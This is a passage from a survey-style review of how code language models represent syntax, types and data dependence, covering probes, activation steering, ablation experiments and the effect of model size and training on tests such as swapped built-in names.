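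*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) measured the similarity of randomly paired programs. The average, depending on the layer, was 0.74 to 0.97 in Code Llama 7B and 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A score of 0.9 for two solutions to the same problem would therefore mean little without that average for comparison. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* neither subtracts the average nor reports the similarity of unrelated functions.

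Length is another complication. In the data that Diera and colleagues used, the average solution had about 280 characters in Python and 1,700 in Rust. Before they controlled for length, language pairs that differed more in length tended to have lower similarity.

Renaming also leaves most of a function unchanged, including every keyword, operator and bracket, and the averaged vector draws on all of these. A representation that ignored names and recorded only syntax would therefore also score high. Showing that a layer represents behaviour would also require its vectors to move when the behaviour changes. If replacing `>` with `<` in `running_max` moved the vector less than renaming did, high similarity would be a poor sign of shared meaning. The paper also reports fairly high similarity in the early layers, where syntax is easy to read, and attributes that similarity to surface syntax.

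A test on code clones, programs that do the same thing in different ways, is more informative because it requires telling related programs from unrelated ones. The researchers labelled two programs as clones if their similarity exceeded a threshold chosen on validation data. In Llama, the F1 score peaked at 0.823 at layer 9, the layer where AST nodes are hardest to predict. In Qwen, it peaked at about 0.86 at layer 38, two layers after the low point for syntax. Asking the models directly gave F1 scores of 0.684 for Llama and 0.768 for Qwen.

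The middle layers seem to contain more information about what a program is for, or at least hold it in a form that a simple similarity score can detect. But programs that solve the same problem may also share constants, output text and algorithms, so recognizing that they do doesn't require fully representing their behaviour.

The same paper also reports evidence that these models handle some aspects of individual languages with distinct sets of neurons, the single units inside a layer. Switching off 315 neurons that the paper associates with Go cut Llama's success rate on Go problems from 34.8% to 4.3%, while its success rate on Python barely changed. Switching off 315 random neurons reduced the Go rate only to 32.9%. The separation was less clear for other languages. For example, switching off Llama's Python neurons also cut its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%.

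### A check on depth

Diera and colleagues checked the middle-layer pattern without relying on raw similarity. They collected 7,735 accepted solutions to programming-contest problems in 11 languages and trained linear probes on the averaged hidden states of each layer. One probe predicted the problem's topic tags, such as graphs or dynamic programming, and another predicted the solution's language.

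Topic scores peaked 50% to 60% of the way through both Code Llama 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then declined gradually. This fits the range for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is layers 31 to 43, or about 48% to 67% of its depth. In Llama-3.1-8B the corresponding range is 25% to 47%, so "middle" refers to quite different depths in different models. Variable roles show a similar tendency. At the inserted mention, paired accuracy in the layer halfway through each model was 0.856 to 0.920, compared with an average of 0.813 to 0.877 over the four layers tested.

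The language probe was close to perfect at almost every layer, including the middle ones. The middle layers therefore still encode the language of the code, though information about the problem is easier to read there. This contradicts the strongest reading of "concept layers", in which the model discards the language and keeps only the code's logic.

Diera and colleagues also found, after subtracting the average and limiting the length of the programs, that solutions to the same problem in two languages had more similar representations than solutions to different problems. The difference was modest, and largest in the middle and later layers. In a separate test, they mapped two languages into the vector space of a third, then used the middle layer to find the solution to the same problem among 100 programs in the other language. The mean reciprocal rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between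 0.19 and 0.22 depending on the third language, compared with about 0.05 for guessing.

One of their three models is StarEncoder, a 145M encoder, so this is a rare comparison of an encoder with large decoders on something other than syntax. StarEncoder's topic scores were lower than both 7B decoders' scores, varied less between layers, and peaked later. This is some evidence that large decoders represent more of a program's purpose than a small encoder does. But the decoders' hidden states are about five times as wide, which gives the probe more features to use, and a topic is a coarse property that names and library calls can reveal. The variable-role test would be a stricter comparison because it controls for some of these cues, but Vasson and colleagues ran it only on decoders.

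## Whether models use what probes find

Finding a property in a model's hidden states does not show whether the model uses it to write code. Probes recovered variable roles well from Gemma models, yet removing role features affected the generated programs hardly more selectively than removing random ones. This question bears on every disagreement about large decoders. If models don't use tree distance to write code, it hardly matters that large decoders encode it less clearly than CodeBERT does, and it isn't surprising that they still write better code.

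A property is used if changing the model's internal information about it changes the output as expected, and stated if the model can write it out on request. A property that is decodable, used or stated need not be either of the other two. Researchers test for use by changing a model's internal values while it runs. They can ablate (remove) part of a hidden state or an attention weight, patch it (replace it with the value from a run on different input), or steer the model by adding a vector to a hidden state.

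### Decodable properties with little effect

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, to predict closing brackets. For example, after `([{}]`, the next closing bracket must be `)`. There were 20 to 40 types of bracket.

Probes could predict both the depth of nesting and the tree distance between two brackets, properties similar to those that earlier studies probed in code. On the harder versions of the task, predicted and real depth had a correlation of 0.67, but removing the directions that the depth probe relied on did not lower the model's accuracy. Removing a few distance directions had almost no effect either. But blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points,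 compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that depth and distance both help to direct it. An ablation that has no effect therefore shows only that the model can do without the information in that place, not that the model never uses it.

The experiment also suggests that a model may represent a property even when a probe on its hidden states fails to find it. The link between two brackets appeared in a single attention weight, which was close to 1 at closing brackets. Anand and colleagues did look at attention, but they measured how many of a syntax tree's relations it covered. A model that attends only to the relation it needs for its next prediction would have low recall on that test but could still write correct code.

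These models have fewer than 140,000 parameters, and their task depends on finding one earlier token. Code often requires several pieces of information at once, so a large decoder may use depth or distance more than these models do.

### Steering models back to the right type

The best evidence that code decoders use a semantic property concerns types. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha had models fill in missing type annotations in Python and TypeScript, where annotations are optional. For example, if a function checks whether `s` reads the same backwards, the missing type of `s` is string.

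Researchers took real programs from GitHub for which a model predicted a type correctly, then made random edits until the model predicted the wrong one. The edits renamed variables or types, or removed other annotations, and none of them changed the right answer. In one 70-line Python program, the right answer was `dict`, but renaming the variable `config` to `__tmp0` made the model predict `Repository`, a hallucinated type.

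Each original program p⁺ and its edited version p⁻ form a pair. Lucchetti and Guha ran the model on hundreds of pairs, recorded the hidden state A at the last token before the missing type, and averaged the differences at each layer ℓ:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p^+,\,p^-) \in D} \left( A_\ell(p^+) - A_\ell(p^-) \right)$$

They then added this vector at the same position while the model processed other edited programs. Each test set had 100 programs, and no type was the correct answer more than four times. Accuracy without steering was zero, because the tests contained only programs the model had got wrong.

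Steering worked best on five adjacent layers in the middle of the model or somewhat after it. In TypeScript, it corrected 50% to 60% of the errors when any kind of edit was allowed, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. Results were broadly similar for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Code Llama Instruct 7B, Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B and two sizes of StarCoderBase. Steering almost always helped more than putting two worked examples in the prompt, so a prompted test can miss information that a model has.

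An earlier version of the paper gives exact figures for StarCoderBase on different test sets. Its experiments steered layers 10 to 14 of the 1B model and layers 19 to 23 of the 7B model. Each cell below gives accuracy with the computed vector, then with a random vector.

| Edits | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 90% / 10% | 75% / 11% | 84% / 7% | 69% / 7% |
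| Annotations removed | 48% / 20% | 41% / 31% | 49% / 11% | 39% / 18% |
| Variables renamed | 24% / 17% | 29% / 26% | 20% / 11% | 26% / 9% |
| Any of these | 36% / 16% | 51% / 11% | 50% / 10% | 40% / 4% |

Even a random vector corrects some errors, probably because the editing stopped as soon as the model's answer became wrong, leaving many programs close to the border between a right and a wrong answer. The computed vector does far better when the edits rename types, but its lead is small when they rename only variables. On TypeScript with the 1B model, that lead is three points, which could be sampling error. Steering therefore does little to restore the right type when the model has lost a helpful variable name and has to rely on how the program uses the variable.

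A vector computed from Python or TypeScript also works on the other language. When types were renamed, the TypeScript vector corrected 85% of the 1B model's errors in Python, compared with 90% for Python's own vector. With all kinds of edit, using the other language's vector reduced the share of errors corrected by more, from 36% to 27% in Python and from 51% to 34% in TypeScript, but both results were still well above those for random vectors. The published version reports comparable transfer for all five models.

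Some of the remaining errors are valid types that are less precise than the programmer's. A model might answer `any`, which permits every type, or `dict` where the programmer wrote the more specific `Config`. Steering worked less well on the sets of programs in which more of the model's original answers passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.69). Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the vector helps the model predict a type but does not make the type more precise.

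### Inference or recall

The vector is an average over many programs and types, so it contains almost no information about which type is right in a particular program. When steering produces the right answer far more often than a random vector does, the model must already have had information about that program's types that its original answer did not reflect. Gorgone and Carcassi's probing results are consistent with this, since they also found types most readable about halfway through the model, at the marker just before the gap.

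It is less clear that the model infers the type from the code. Most of the models had trained on the original programs, including their annotations. The vector points from edited code towards original code, so adding it could make the model's representation of an edited program similar enough to that of the original for the model to recall the annotation. Transfer between languages doesn't rule this out, because both languages could share a general direction from odd-looking code to ordinary code. Recall might also explain why steering restores so much after an edit that renames types, although it explains the weak results for renamed variables less well.

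Two changes to the experiment would help decide between these explanations. Researchers could use programs written after the model's training ended, which it cannot have memorised. They could also edit the body of a function so that the correct type changes, for example by replacing `x + 1` with `len(x)`. If the steered model then gave the new type, it would be using the code in the prompt.

### Interventions on syntax

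Steering can correct syntax errors too. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters fail to balance parentheses. They found that many attention heads and neurons predict the next token independently. Some are reliable across a wide range of inputs, while others promote wrong tokens, and an error occurs when the unreliable ones dominate. Steering raised some models from 0% accuracy to around 100% without harming their general coding ability, so a model that always fails a syntax task can still contain nearly everything it needs to do it.

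Negative results from such interventions are harder to interpret. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of ten code decoders that determine which programming language the model writes. This property is coarser than syntax-tree structure, but the same methods would apply to both. The researchers ablated each attention head and each feed-forward block in turn and kept those with the largest effect on the choice between Python and another language. They then reduced these to a smaller set where possible, patched it into a run on Python code, and compared the result with 30 random sets of the same size.

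With 12 components kept, the chosen set beat the random ones in only 1 of 15 combinations of base model and language. With 40, it did so in 6. Steering made the other language's syntax the most likely next token in none of the 15 cases with 12 components and in 6 with 40. An earlier version of the study used only 12 components and reported that steering never worked.

The choice of prompts mattered even more. On short prompts that end where the model must choose a language, the score for language preference was about 1.6 out of 2. On ordinary code it was about 0.01, and no intervention had any effect, because the model was not choosing a language at that point. A test of data dependence could also show no effect if it measures the output at a point where no variable is expected.

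Redundant cues can also hide what a model uses. When a prompt named Rust explicitly, Kumar and colleagues could drop any one component from their steering set without changing the result, since the prompt contained many other cues to the language. Syntax and dependences also leave several cues in code, such as indentation, keywords and repeated names, so a model could use all of them and still show no change when a researcher removes one.

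### Interventions on dependence

The most direct causal test of data dependence uses toy programs. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) trained a transformer on chains of assignments mixed with irrelevant ones. Given the chain `a = 4`, `b = a`, `c = b`, for example, the model must give the value of `c`. It learned to do this with over 99.9% accuracy, regardless of the chain's length.

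To trace how the model did this, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain, ran the model on the changed program, and patched parts of that run into a run on the original. If a patch makes the model answer with the new number, the patched part carries the value along the chain. Unlike a probe, this tests whether the model uses the information. But this model trained only on this task and could not have reached such accuracy without following the chains. A model trained on GitHub may not need to follow them, because it has many other ways to guess the next token.

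Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied the code decoder Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 15 other models. They wrote 24,300 short Python programs whose answer is always a single digit, then used a linear probe to test whether the digit could be decoded from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. To test whether the model itself could use that hidden state, they patched it into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

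In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, probes could decode the digit an average of 10.7 layers before the model's later layers could turn it into an answer, a gap of 38% of the model's depth. The gap was between 24% and 42% in the other models. Probes could decode the digit at similar depths for loops and for the same loops written out step by step, and the two forms differed only after that.

The gap probably overstates how long the information goes unused. The patched prompt contains no code, so a layer that would normally combine a partial result with information read later from the program cannot do so. Chen and colleagues also tested a program's result rather than the dependences that lead to it.

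To test whether a large decoder uses the dependences that a probe finds, researchers could remove the directions the probe uses to link a variable to its source while the model completes a program. If the model uses those directions, it should pick wrong or outdated variables more often than when researchers remove random directions, but its syntax should stay intact. Checking the syntax would distinguish a loss of dependence information from general damage to the model.

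### Writing the analysis out

In *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, Su and McMillan studied the question through models' outputs. They prompted GPT-4o mini and Gemini to write out syntax trees, call graphs and data-flow graphs, and fine-tuned Code Llama 13B and Jam, a 350M decoder trained only on Java, to do the same. For prompted models, the table gives scores without and with a worked example. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

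| Task | GPT-4o mini | Gemini | Code Llama, fine-tuned | Jam, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST, Java | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| AST, C/C++ | 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.85 | 0.61 | not tested |
| Call graph, Java | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Call graph, C/C++ | 0.16 / 0.22 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.31 | not tested |
| Data flow, Java | 0.005 / 0.049 | 0.005 / 0.052 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
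| Data flow, C/C++ | 0.002 / 0.006 | 0.002 / 0.009 | 0.12 | not tested |

Su and McMillan's AST scores look worse than those in *Exploring Code Analysis* largely because their grading was stricter. Ma, Lin and colleagues accepted any reasonable tree, whereas Su and McMillan required srcML's XML format and scored each answer by how many characters differed from the tool's output. Without an example, GPT-4o mini wrapped a Java method in a class called `ClassName` and used tags such as `assign` that srcML would not have used there. Adding one example to the prompt raised its score from 0.45 to 0.80, more likely because the model learned the format than because it learned Java's grammar.

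The character score also gives a model some credit for copying the code, because srcML output contains the program's own text between the tags. Nearly all of the Java trees from the fine-tuned Code Llama failed to parse as XML, mainly because the researchers cut its output off at 512 tokens, but they still scored 0.77.

Format alone is unlikely to explain such low scores for graphs, but the reference answers have problems too. In one published Java example, GPT-4o mini listed calls from `prepareCell` to `prepareRow`, `getCellCount` and `addCell`. All three calls are in the code it received, but none is in the reference graph, which seems to leave out methods whose bodies were not in the prompt. Su and McMillan count the call to `prepareRow` as an error. GPT-4o mini also missed a real call in the same example. Fine-tuning would teach a model the conventions of the reference graphs, which may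 partly explain why Code Llama reached 0.91 on Java call graphs.

### Fine-tuning in both directions

Su and McMillan then tested whether training on static analysis makes a model better at coding. They fine-tuned Code Llama and Jam on an analysis task before fine-tuning them on summarising, generating or translating code. The analysis training mostly made no difference. Code Llama scored 51.4 out of 100 on summarising Java without it and between 51.2 and 51.4 with it.

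There were some exceptions. Extra training on data-flow tasks raised Code Llama's score for generating Java, which measures textual similarity to the reference, from 31.4 to 34.2, and training on call-graph tasks lowered it to 28.9. On C/C++ contest problems, the data-flow training increased the share of programs that compiled from 45% to 57% and the share that passed their tests from 2.4% to 4.8%. Pass rates this low come from only a handful of solved problems. In the translation test that ran the programs, none passed with or without the extra training, so that test could not have detected harm and was unlikely to detect a benefit.

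They also tested the reverse, fine-tuning Code Llama on coding tasks and then prompting it for analyses. It did badly, scoring 0.06 on Java syntax trees and 0.01 on call graphs after training to generate code. But the comparison was with models fine-tuned on the analyses, and the study gives no score for Code Llama before any fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning on coding tasks helped, hurt or did nothing. Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model produce the kind of output it was trained on, whatever the prompt. The researchers seem to have met this problem, since they told the model in one prompt not to give "the summary again".

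Su and McMillan conclude from these results that language models do not use static analysis when they code. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that writing out an analysis and writing code are largely separate skills in these models. Similarly, many fluent English speakers could not draw a sentence's grammatical tree, and practice at drawing trees might not improve their speech.

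The lack of benefit from fine-tuning is also expected under either account of what happens inside the model. A model that ignores data dependence when it writes code won't use what it learns from listing dependences, and one that already tracks them learns only a new way to write them down. Steering is more informative because it changes the hidden states directly and tests for a particular change in the answer. For types, the steering results favour the account in which the model has usable information but sometimes fails to use it. Steering does not distinguish the accounts for tree relations or data dependence in large code decoders, because the available interventions there concern brackets, the choice of language and a program's final result.

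## Whether size or training makes the difference

Large decoders could have weaker syntax scores because of their size or because of their design and training. CodeBERT and StarCoder differ in at least five ways: size, attention mask, training objective, data and tokenizer. StarCoder has over 120 times as many parameters and trained on far more code. Its tokenizer also splits names differently, which changes the hidden states available to a probe.

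### What each comparison holds fixed

No single comparison removes all these differences except the one of interest, but some remove most of them.

| Comparison | The same in both | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT and StarCoder | basic transformer design | size, attention mask, objective, data, tokenizer |
| SantaCoder and Code Llama 7B | attention mask, most of the objective | size, data, tokenizer |
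| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | attention mask, tokenizer, kind of data | size, amount of data |
| Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B | size, architecture | further training, mostly on code |
| CodeSSM and RoCoder | approximate size, amount of data | architecture |

Size is rarely the only difference between models, even in the same family, because developers often train larger models on more data. Google trained Gemma 3 4B on 4 trillion tokens and the 12B model on 12 trillion. Comparisons across families are harder to interpret. For example, the two models in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* differ in developer and training as well as size.

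Larger models do not always do better than smaller ones in the same family. Code Llama 70B draws control flow graphs far better than 13B, GPT-5 scores below GPT-5-nano on data dependence, and probes recover variable roles about equally well from Gemma 3 4B and 12B.

### Swapped built-in names

The best-known evidence that size can make semantic errors worse comes from Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. They tested how language models complete a Python program that has swapped the names of two built-in functions. One example begins:

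```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `len` prints and `print` returns a length, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. The inner call finds the length and the outer call prints it. The usual `print(len(x))` would print `x` itself and then crash, because the printing function returns `None`, which has no length.

Both bodies are valid Python with syntax trees of the same shape, so a model cannot choose between them by grammar alone. To choose correctly, it must use the data dependence between each name and the first line. A model that favours the usual body either does not represent that dependence or gives it less weight than the patterns of ordinary code.

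The researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub and added a swap before each one. They gave the models the swap, the function's first line and its description, then compared the probabilities of two bodies: the original, which was now wrong, and a corrected one. Every model always gave the wrong body the higher probability, so accuracy was zero at every size. The loss did vary:

$$-\log \frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

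The measure rises as a model becomes more confident in the wrong body. The table shows its correlation with model size, both on a logarithmic scale. A positive correlation means that larger models did worse.

| Family | Sizes tested | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | six, 0.125B to 13B | 0.94 |
| GPT-3 | four, 0.35B to 175B | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT | four, 0.35B to 175B | 0.94 |
| CodeGen, several languages | four, 0.35B to 16B | 0.46 |
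| CodeGen, further trained on Python | four, 0.35B to 16B | 0.10 |
| Codex | two, 12B and 175B | −1.00 |
| FLAN-T5 | five, 0.08B to 11B | 0.01 |

Larger versions of the general language models OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT were more confident in the wrong answer. CodeGen, the code decoder tested at the most sizes, showed a mostly flat trend, and its correlation of 0.46 across four models could easily be chance. Codex's perfect correlation isn't evidence of a trend, because it comes from only two models and any two points lie on a line.

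A higher loss does not show that a larger model represents less. Suppose the swap has no effect on the predictions of either a small or a large model. The small one gives the usual body 10 times the probability of the correct one, while the large one, which has learned ordinary Python better, gives it 1,000 times the probability. The loss is then 2.4 for the small model and 6.9 for the large one. The wrong body is also the one published on GitHub, so a model that had memorised the function would give it a higher probability.

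Training made a difference among models of the same size. The CodeGen models with extra training on Python did worse than the multi-language models they were based on. OpenAI made two of its GPT-3.5 models by training a 175B Codex model further on human demonstrations in English. Both lost Codex's advantage and did worse than the original GPT-3, which is the same size.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed four early chat models both versions of each program and asked which was more likely to be correct. Anthropic's two models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time, while random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The prompt allowed only a number as the answer, so the models could not work through the swap in writing.

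### Swapped operators in newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the built-in swap on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test swaps operators instead. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a program in a small C-like language and formal rules for what each symbol does. The models had to predict the final value of every variable. In one version of the rules, familiar operators exchange meanings, so `+` subtracts and `-` adds. In another, unfamiliar symbols replace the operators and keywords.

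The researchers wrote the rules in two notations, a coarse one that handles an expression in larger steps and a fine one that breaks it into single operations. The table gives accuracy on 162 short programs, first with the coarse rules and then with the fine ones. The two Qwen2.5 models without reasoning training were prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Reasoning training | Normal meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
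|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | no | 70% / 68% | 2% / 4% | 48% / 41% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | no | 77% / 69% | 8% / 3% | 56% / 33% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 14B | yes | 81% / 58% | 2% / 2% | 40% / 29% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | yes | 93% / 95% | 21% / 3% | 72% / 77% |
| QwQ 32B | yes | 98% / 98% | 71% / 7% | 82% / 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | 99% / 100% | 79% / 79% | 94% / 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 100% / 99% | 97% / 98% | 94% / 100% |

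With the coarse rules, the three 32B models range from 8% to 71% on swapped operators, so differences in training matter far more than the step from 14B to 32B. Size still matters on new symbols, where going from 14B to 32B adds 32 and 48 points for DeepSeek's reasoning model with the two notations, whereas the ordinary Qwen2.5 model gains 8 points with one and loses 8 with the other. A model may therefore benefit more from extra size if it has been trained to work through problems.

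QwQ's score fell from 71% to 7% when only the notation of the rules changed. The programs and the swap stayed the same, which is a reason not to read any of these scores as a fixed ability. *Code over Words* (2026) reports that format had a similar effect on Llama 3. When a game's rules were in English, the 70B model was more likely than the 8B model to keep to the usual meanings of words. Writing the rules as code reversed the trend, and the larger model did better.

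Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores show that by 2025 some models had largely overcome this failure on short programs, but not on long ones. On computer-generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, swapping the operators lowered Gemini's accuracy from 69% to 26% with the coarse rules and to 39% with the fine ones.

Open coding models still have trouble with a simpler version of the task. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked models only whether a program would run without a semantic error and, if not, which rule it would break. The models did especially poorly when the language's rules were altered, for example by swapping the meanings of multiplication and division, so that `i * n` rather than `i / n` causes an error when `n` is zero. This suggests that long calculations are not the only cause of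 the failures in the earlier test.

### Edits to control flow, data flow and names

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, tested ordinary Python instead of altered languages. They edited correct solutions to programming problems without changing what the programs did, cut off the rest of each solution and had ten models complete it. They then ran the problem's tests. The effect of an edit on one program is

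$$\lvert A(x') - A(x) \rvert$$

where x is the original beginning, x′ is the edited one, and A is 1 if the completed program passes and 0 if it fails. The average over all programs is 0 if the edits never matter.

The control-flow edits reverse an `if` condition and swap its branches. If line 4 of `running_max` read `if x <= best:`, the model would have to leave `best` unchanged in that branch and update it under `else`. In one published example, StarCoder wrote the branches in their original order, which made the program wrong.

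Other edits swap two independent statements, give a variable a new name from its second assignment onwards (which tests data flow), or rename variables throughout. Hooda and colleagues list types as a concept worth testing but made no edits for them, because Python does not require programmers to declare types. These are the average effects on problems from CodeContests, their largest dataset.

| Model | Random names | Reversed `if` | Reordered statements | New name from second assignment |
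|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.1% | 29.7% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.8% | 29.5% | 9.3% | 24.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 17.2% | 28.6% | 9.1% | 26.0% |
| Code Llama 7B | 22.2% | 27.0% | 9.2% | 20.2% |
| Code Llama 13B | 21.5% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 29.4% |
| Code Llama 34B | 16.5% | 32.0% | 7.0% | 26.6% |
| StarCoder | 16.9% | 30.9% | 6.4% | 22.9% |
| PaLM 2 64B | 18.2% | 26.4% | 8.1% | 23.1% |
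| PaLM 2 340B | 15.6% | 27.3% | 7.6% | 18.6% |
| PaLM 2-S* 24B, for code | 13.2% | 29.4% | 5.5% | 18.3% |

Hooda and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to understand all these concepts better. Their figures support this for names and, to a lesser extent, for reordered statements, but not for reversed conditions, where Llama 2 gains about one point from 7B to 70B and Code Llama gets worse from 7B to 34B. The data-flow results are too noisy to show whether size helps, with at most 277 pairs of programs per model.

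The effect of training on code also varies. Code Llama 7B is less sensitive than Llama 2 7B to every edit in the table. At 13B, Code Llama is less sensitive than Llama 2 to name changes and reordering, but more sensitive to reversed conditions and broken data flow. Extra training does not necessarily remove a model's reliance on names. When Shen and colleagues tried changing the prompt and fine-tuning, misleading names still lowered performance.

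The scoring makes the comparison between model sizes less reliable. Hooda and colleagues left out the problems each model could not solve, so a stronger model's average includes harder problems, on which an edit may do more damage. This could hide some improvement with size.

StarCoder's errors on reversed conditions also appear to depend on how common an operator is. Its training data contained `>` 3.8 times as often as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` changed its success rate by 16.9 percentage points, while the opposite replacement changed it by 1.5. If the errors came only from a failure to represent which branch runs, the two replacements should have had similar effects.

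Familiarity could also explain why these results differ from those of the built-in swap. Programmers choose different variable names all the time, so a larger model has many examples to learn from that the choice rarely matters. They almost never exchange `len` and `print`, so more training on ordinary code mainly strengthens the association between each name and its usual meaning.

### The missing series of sizes

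Probes could show whether hidden states also change with size. The clearest design would be to apply the same syntax and semantics probes to several sizes of one decoder, all trained on the same data. No such study seems to exist for Qwen2.5-Coder, StarCoder2, DeepSeek-Coder or Pythia.

*ConceptCoder* (2026) comes close, using linear probes for code concepts on Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 at 3B and 7B. But it fine-tunes the models on those same concepts before probing them, so the results don't show what the original models had learned. *DeepCodeProbe* (2024) enlarged several small models without changing their architecture, and found diminishing returns in how much syntax they captured. Those models receive a representation of the syntax as input, so they are weak evidence about decoders that have to recover it from a sequence of tokens.

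Pythia would suit the task well because it is a series of decoders, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. Its developers also published many intermediate versions of each model. Studies of English have already compared Pythia models of different sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that they tend to develop a given ability after about the same number of training tokens. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), the 410M model was nearly as good as the 12B model at telling apart the senses of ambiguous words.

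If code followed the same pattern, some apparent effects of size would come from the amount of training. North and colleagues have recovered variable types from Pythia 2.8B, so it should be feasible to probe Pythia models of other sizes for types, tree distance and data flow.

### Different architecture or training at a fixed size

Comparing models of similar size shows how much other factors can matter. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares two such models trained on the same amount of data, a transformer called RoCoder and a state space model called CodeSSM. CodeSSM replaces attention with filters, called kernels, that combine information from tokens according to the distance between them. Neither model generates code, so the comparison cannot show the effect of a decoder's attention mask.

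The team overlaps with Anand and colleagues' and used the same clustering method and three tasks. After pretraining, CodeSSM represented syntax better than RoCoder. On data flow, the two scored about the same in the early layers, but CodeSSM was clearly ahead in the deeper ones, where RoCoder's scores fell. Architecture can therefore affect how well a model represents both syntax and semantics, even when size is the same.

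When fine-tuned to predict types, CodeSSM lost syntactic information, particularly about tokens close together in the tree, while RoCoder became better at these short distances. RoCoder's improvement is an exception to Anand and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models encode such relations less well. CodeSSM lost very little when it was fine-tuned to match questions to answers.

Wu and colleagues trace CodeSSM's loss to its early layers, whose kernels shifted towards nearby tokens during training on types. With only two kernels per layer, the model had little capacity to track near and distant tokens at once. When they built versions with more kernels, one with 8 raised the F1 score for type prediction from 59.2% to 61.2%, while one with 1,024 reached only 60.4%. The 8-kernel version also did better on both search tasks, so the arrangement of the added capacity mattered more than its amount.

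Training can also improve the code a model writes without changing the structure researchers measure in the model. Anand and colleagues compared a version of CodeT5 with CodeRL, the same model after reinforcement learning that rewards working programs. CodeRL writes considerably better code, but its attention weights cover no more of the syntax and data-flow relations.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed two general-purpose 7B decoders through later stages of training. In OLMo-2, probe scores jumped during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and then levelled off. In Olmo-3, recall fell over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, while probe scores showed no trend. Each result comes from a single training run, but size cannot explain either change because each model's size stayed the same throughout.
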